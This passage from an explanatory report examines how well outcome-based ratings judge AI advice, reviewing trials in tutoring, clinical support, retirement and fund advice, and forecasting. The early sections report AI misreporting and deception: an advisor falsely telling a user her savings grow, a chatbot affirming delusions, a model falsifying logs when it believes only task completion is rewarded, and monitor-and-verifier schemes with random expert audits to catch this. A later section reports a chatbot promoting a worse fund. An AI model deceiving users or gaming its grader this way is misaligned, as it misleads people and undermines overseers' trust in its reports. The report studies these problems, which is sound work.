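Hindsight feedback misses harms that appear after the rating. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error from ignoring later results shrinks exponentially as the waiting time grows, but the decline can be slow. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, results after the first year can still make up 89% of the total value (0.99¹²), and the wait would have to be 30 years to bring that share below 3%.

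Harm to a person's judgment may also be slow to show. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites reports of people who told a chatbot about frightening and increasingly delusional ideas. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Someone in this state might still believe the chatbot a week later and so rate it highly.

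A second problem arises when the advisor reports its own results. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her that they are growing. Their analysis excludes this case by assuming that the AI system can't directly control what the person sees. If it can, waiting longer to rate it doesn't help, because her ratings still depend on what it tells her.

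*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that training can make a model's false reports depend more on what it believes earns a reward. The researchers gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A version from early in reinforcement learning behaved much the same either way. A later version was far more likely to break a promise or falsify a log when it believed the grader rewarded only finishing the task. Bank statements and other records that the advisor can't alter are therefore safer evidence than its own summary.

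Hindsight also fails if nobody looks for the result. In the study with 200 people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't blame an advisor for talking them out of a good purchase. Buyers learned whether their product was suitable, but not whether a cheaper one would have been. The researchers' measure of true utility included such overspending, but buyers couldn't account for it in their ratings. Training on the driver's ratings would likewise reward recommending needless radiators, because a new radiator also stops the leak.

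Giving raters more information reduces this problem. In the simulated shopping tests, ratings and true utility matched best when the customer learned everything about the options. For the driver, this would mean having a mechanic examine the old radiator after the garage removed it.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead

A developer could also reward an advisor for sound reasoning and honest conduct, whatever the result. A judge could then mark down an advisor for recommending a radiator without asking about the gasket. Unlike results, reasoning is available immediately and doesn't depend on luck.

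*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses this approach for research plans. One AI model writes a 1,000-word plan for an experiment. A stronger model then writes a detailed assessment and scores the plan by how good it looks, rather than by the experiment's results. This is quicker than running every experiment, but a plan that scores well can still fail.

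The driver can't judge the advisor's reasoning, because she knows nothing about cars and would reward explanations that sound good to her. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly accepted consistent arguments for wrong answers. Rewarding reasoning therefore requires a judge who knows more than the user, or who can at least check the advisor's claims.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to detect deception by another AI system. A monitor reads the full record of what the system did, including steps the user never sees, and reports any deception. A verifier checks the monitor's claim against the record. The monitor earns reward if it is right and loses reward if it is wrong, and the AI system loses reward for any deception the verifier confirms.

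Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy for the AI system if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty for deception is larger than the gain. The result still holds if the verifier's errors are small enough. In a simulated online shop, their method increased success without deception by 39.8% over the best alternative they tested. It also worked when the monitor was less capable than the model it monitored.

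A user of such a system still has to trust the monitor and the verifier. This is like trusting the software that checks a mathematical proof, except that the monitor and the verifier are language models and can be wrong about what counts as good advice.

Experts can also judge a small share of cases in full while users rate the rest. Lang and colleagues mention combining expensive complete evaluations with cheap partial ones in this way. If misleading a user raises the assistant's score by 0.5 points, and an expert who always notices examines one conversation in 20, the penalty has to exceed 10 points for honesty to score higher on average. The assistant must also be unable to tell which conversations the expert will examine. A company whose assistant diagnoses cars could pay mechanics to inspect a random sample of those cars before the owners pay for repairs.

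## Measured effects of AI advice in teaching, medicine, money and forecasting

Most studies described so far measured how people reacted to AI advice. A smaller number, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, measured how it affected the people who received it. Teaching has the best evidence, because schools can assign whole classes at random and test everyone afterwards. Patients and investors often wait longer for results, or can't see the ones that matter, so researchers tend to measure something that shows up sooner. Forecasts are the easiest advice to score.

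### Four trials of AI in the classroom

Education researchers usually report the effects of trials in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of her class to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. For eight weeks, teachers in those classrooms planned and led lessons in which pairs of students worked with Gemini. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons from teachers with the same training. An outside company wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26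 standard deviations more than the other students, but with so few classrooms the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In each school, randomly chosen grades used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for students behind in maths. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, some of them with other practice software. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

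Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI study assistant to their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In courses taught by instructors from both groups, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in the sections with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker. Students with access also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

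In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design their own AI tools, such as tutors for exam practice and role-plays with simulated business people. Randomly chosen classes started using the tools at once, and the others started a term later. The researchers compared how the two groups' exam scores had changed from earlier years. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI.

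The table translates these effects into what a student might notice. The last column uses the same error rates as earlier calculations.

| Trial | Effect on scores or grades | Chance that a student with AI outscores one without | Students needed per group to detect the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | +0.26 SD | 57% | 190 |
| 19 universities | +0.32 SD | 59% | 120 |
| Tennessee | about +0.07 SD | 52% | 2,500 |
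| Maryland | −0.37 SD | 40% | 90 |

If AI made no difference, the chance in the third column would be 50%. No student could detect such effects from her own marks or by comparing them with a friend's. The last column applies to students whose results are independent. Students in the same class share a teacher, so real trials need more students than it shows.

An average gain can also be unevenly shared. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at maths gained more. Google and Fab AI estimated that a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

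### Why the classroom results differ

The trials differ in how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms used it for at least 12 hours. In Tennessee, the typical student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where she made a mistake. The Tennessee trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't show whether Khanmigo added anything.

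Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the Maryland students with access to the assistant ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from the students who tried it, their grades must have fallen by roughly 2 to 2.5 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. A drop that large is hard to believe, and Bartanen argues that such a little-used tool should have had almost no effect.

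The assistant might have changed how instructors taught or how students studied, even if students didn't open it. But with about 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also have produced much of the gap. The Maryland result is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

Li and colleagues think their trial succeeded because instructors designed the tools themselves, whereas other researchers had imposed a uniform tool. This may be part of the reason, but Maryland's instructors had some control too. They chose which course materials the assistant could use and whether it should guide students towards an answer or give it to them. At the end of term, only two instructors had it set to guide students, according to Bartanen.

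*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

### What students and teachers notice instead

Students usually judge an AI tutor by how practice goes, which can mislead them. Oreopoulos and Low report that in an experiment by Bastani and others, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. Such a student would have seen her practice scores rise and reasonably concluded that the AI was teaching her. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

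Satisfaction was also a poor guide in the trial at 19 universities. Exam results improved, but course evaluations didn't detectably change, so a university that compared courses by their evaluations would have missed the gain. When the researchers asked students in the AI classes directly, 16 times as many said the AI tools had improved the course as said the tools had made it worse. But only 41% of students answered, and those who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply.

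In a study described by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Christian Rojas and two colleagues found the opposite pattern. They encouraged one section of an economics course to use AI and barred another from using it. AI improved engagement and confidence but had no measurable effect on exam scores. The sections had only 29 and 28 students, so the study could easily have missed an effect of up to about two-thirds of a standard deviation, twice the gain that Li and colleagues found.

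The person who sees the benefit of AI advice may also not be the person it harms. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated, and students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial scored lower in final exams. The title of Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) summarises the problem. A teacher notices immediately that AI saves her time, but she would need a comparison class to notice that it lowered her students' scores.

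Comparing keen users with everyone else doesn't solve the problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on about 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. This is more than the average gain in Tennessee, but the keen users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

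Even a good trial produces several figures, and people with a stake in the result can choose which to quote. Khan founded Khan Academy, which had no part in designing or running the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he says he wants to anchor on a gain of 0.14 SD, which is Oreopoulos and Low's estimate for a student who takes part actively for a full year. A school deciding whether to offer the programme should expect the smaller average of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because some students will leave or hardly practise.

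### Medical and personal advice

Patients see whether they recover, but they rarely learn whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers can instead ask doctors to check the records for mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI aid, developed with OpenAI, that warned them about possible errors. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the aid than among those without it.

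Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The errors could still have caused harm that these reports missed, because many patients at such clinics would get better whatever the clinician did. If the aid lowered the share who don't recover from 4% to 3.5%, a study would need about 18,000 patients in each group to detect the difference, and a patient could not detect it from her own case alone.

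The clinicians who used the aid in Nairobi were trained and could recognise a bad suggestion. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, such as call an ambulance or wait. Participants used one of three AI models or, in the control group, whatever source they liked.

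| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an AI model did no better than the control group. A model's record when researchers give it the full scenario is therefore weak evidence of how well it will advise someone who has to decide which symptoms to mention. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants couldn't have discovered the problem from the conversations, because only the researchers knew the right answers.

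Chen and colleagues' trial at a Chinese hospital involved real patients, but it left open whether their health improved.

Advice about careers or relationships may have no correct answer to compare it with, but researchers can ask people later how they are doing. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, did so in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. In a randomised trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with the model.

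A participant in this trial who felt better after the conversation might well have credited the advice. Only the control group shows that a chat about something else would have helped as much. A few weeks may also be too short to judge some advice, since a career change can take years to show its benefits.

### Simulated lifetimes of financial advice

Advice about saving for retirement takes decades to prove right or wrong. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, therefore simulated the decades. They asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI model when seeking advice about spending and investing. The simulation then repeated four steps for each year of a virtual person's life:

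1. It took the person's current age, income, job status and savings.
2. It picked a message from a survey respondent in a similar position and replaced the respondent's figures with the virtual person's.
3. GPT-5.2 answered the message, and a second request turned its answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation followed these recommendations through a year of random changes in wages, employment and investment returns.

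The advice was mostly conventional. More than 99% of the virtual people invested in the stock market, with nearly all of that money in diversified funds, and almost everyone over 30 had substantial savings. By contrast, about 40% of the people who wrote the messages had less than $10,000 saved (Blumberg, 2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*).

The model did less well when circumstances changed. People who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retired people spent their money too slowly. A more detailed message from the researchers improved the advice on spending, but the model still did little to rebalance investments after prices moved.

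Choukhmane and colleagues measured the advice against life cycle theory, economists' standard account of how people should save, invest and spend over a lifetime. They found that most respondents would move closer to what the theory recommends if they followed the advice. The results don't establish whether people would actually follow it for forty years, or whether the theory covers everything people want from their money.

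In the simulation, messages written by men also led to about 5% more wealth at retirement than messages written by women, a gap Blumberg puts at nearly $60,000. No single investor would see this difference, because share prices often move by more than 5% in a year. A woman looking at her balance at 65 could not tell that her advice had been more cautious.

To find the cause, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" at random to messages that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference in how much the model recommended investing in shares came from what men and women asked. The other third came from the model answering the same question differently when the label changed. A user can check for this in a minute by asking the same question with and without her gender, rather than waiting forty years to see the outcome.

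### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

GPT-5.2 had no instruction to sell anything in the simulation. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a chatbot that did. Participants in their online experiment decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One fund charged more for each purchase and the other took a larger percentage at the end. The amount an investor receives is:

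*final value* = (*x* − *b*) × (1 − *a*) × *growth*

Here *x* is the amount she pays each period, *b* is the fee per purchase, *a* is the final percentage fee, and *growth* depends only on the index. Since both funds have the same growth, the one with the larger product of the first two terms is better whatever the market does, and economists say it dominates the other.

Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while fund B charges $4 and 1%. For someone who invests $200 at a time, the amount left from each purchase after both fees, before any gains or losses, is $191.04 in A and $194.04 in B, so B is always better by about 1.6%. For someone who invests $50 at a time, it is $47.04 in A and $45.54 in B, so A is always better.

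The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, promoted either the better or the worse fund, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, and promoting the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. The chatbot's influence was about as strong when participants knew it came from a bank that would profit from their choice.

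Human advisors who earned a commission also steered people towards the fund they were promoting, but the bank's chatbot beat them by 9.9 percentage points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Professional financial advisors did better than other people, but not as well as the chatbot.

Disclosure worked better in Erlei's market with AI sellers, where revealing an AI's objective also changed which objective sellers chose. In the fund experiment, the chatbot's instructions stayed the same, so disclosure could help only if investors discounted the advice, and apparently they didn't. Real companies have similar opportunities. Blumberg reports that AI models often recommended particular companies' index funds without being asked, and quotes Tim de Silva warning that developers may have an incentive to sell certain products.

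A customer who chose the worse fund would not notice from her result, since her investment would still grow in a rising market. Unlike in most cases, she could calculate exactly how the other fund would compare by putting its fees into the formula, even before investing. But someone who could easily do this calculation would have had little need for the advice.

### A loss figure without a comparison

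In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from an AI chatbot, according to PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit if people doubt chatbots.

The 19% figure doesn't show whether the advice was bad. Suppose shares fall in one year out of four. Then a quarter of the people who followed sound advice to buy a diversified fund would have lost money after a year, many of them more than $100. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how many people gained by following a chatbot, how much they gained, and how many lost money with a human advisor or no advisor. People may also blame a chatbot for a loss they would have made anyway, or not know that its advice cost them money, like the investors in the dominated fund.

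### Forecasts that anyone can score

Forecasting avoids many of these difficulties, because the event happens in public and several forecasters can answer the same question. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models and 346 managers compared projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30. The projects had also started after the models' training data ended, so neither the people nor the models could have known the results.

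The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the final one using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

Because the test covered only thirty projects, the uncertainty around 0.74 is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.87 by a standard approximation. The researchers also tested many models, so the top score was probably due in part to luck. But luck doesn't as easily explain why several models scored above 0.60. The test measured success only by how much backers pledged, so it doesn't show which projects became good businesses.

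A user who checked the results herself would need about 72 independent pairs from each forecaster to distinguish 79% accuracy from 60%. She could collect these from public pages in an afternoon if someone had recorded the forecasts beforehand. At one question a week, collecting them would take more than a year.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on a wider range of events. Several AI agents separately search the news and estimate a probability, and a supervising agent then looks up the points they disagree on. Language models tend to hedge, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. A statistical correction therefore moves the forecast away from 50%. As in Foster and Hart's method, a past record helps to correct the next forecast.

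On ForecastBench, a public test that regularly adds new questions, the system did as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In prediction markets, people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. On 1,610 questions from active markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. A forecaster who is less accurate than her rivals overall can therefore still be worth consulting if her errors differ from theirs. If the market is 10 percentage points too high on a question and the AI system is 14 points too low, their average is only 2 points too low.

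An AI system tested on past events may have learned the results in training, or its search may return an article written afterwards, a problem that rarely arises with people. Alur and colleagues built a procedure to detect such leaks and also tested the system on markets that were still open. If a user asks her assistant whether it would have predicted last year's election, a correct answer doesn't show that it can forecast.

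The questions on a scoreboard may also differ from the user's own. Alur and colleagues complain that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings. Good forecasts of chess ratings are weak evidence that an advisor can predict whether a used car will last another year, and no prediction market covers that car.

### Speed, visibility and comparison

The fields differ in when results arrive, what the user sees, and whether anyone can tell what would have happened otherwise.

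| Field | When results arrive | What the user sees | What a comparison requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Weeks to months | Practice results and grades | Similar classes without the AI, tested without its help |
| Medicine | Days to years | Whether she recovers | Thousands of patients, or expert review of records |
| Personal advice | Weeks to years | How she feels | People who had a different conversation |
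| Retirement saving | Decades | Her balance | A simulation, or decades of waiting |
| Two funds with the same index | Years | Her balance | Arithmetic |
| Public forecasts | Days to months | Whether the event happened | Other forecasts of the same events |

Fast results are not always useful. Practice scores arrive within minutes, but they suggested the opposite of GPT-4's actual effect on students who had unrestricted access to it. Retirement balances are visible and precise, but they arrive too late to help anyone choose an advisor.

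Getting outcomes quickly matters more for judging AI than for judging people because models change so often. During the nine weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the result reflects a mixture of the two. The Maryland study tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in late 2025, and its results appeared in October 2026, when much stronger models were available. A forecasting system can answer hundreds of questions and have a public record while people are still using it. A 25-year-old who follows GPT-5.2's advice on retirement will find out in the 2060s how well it worked.
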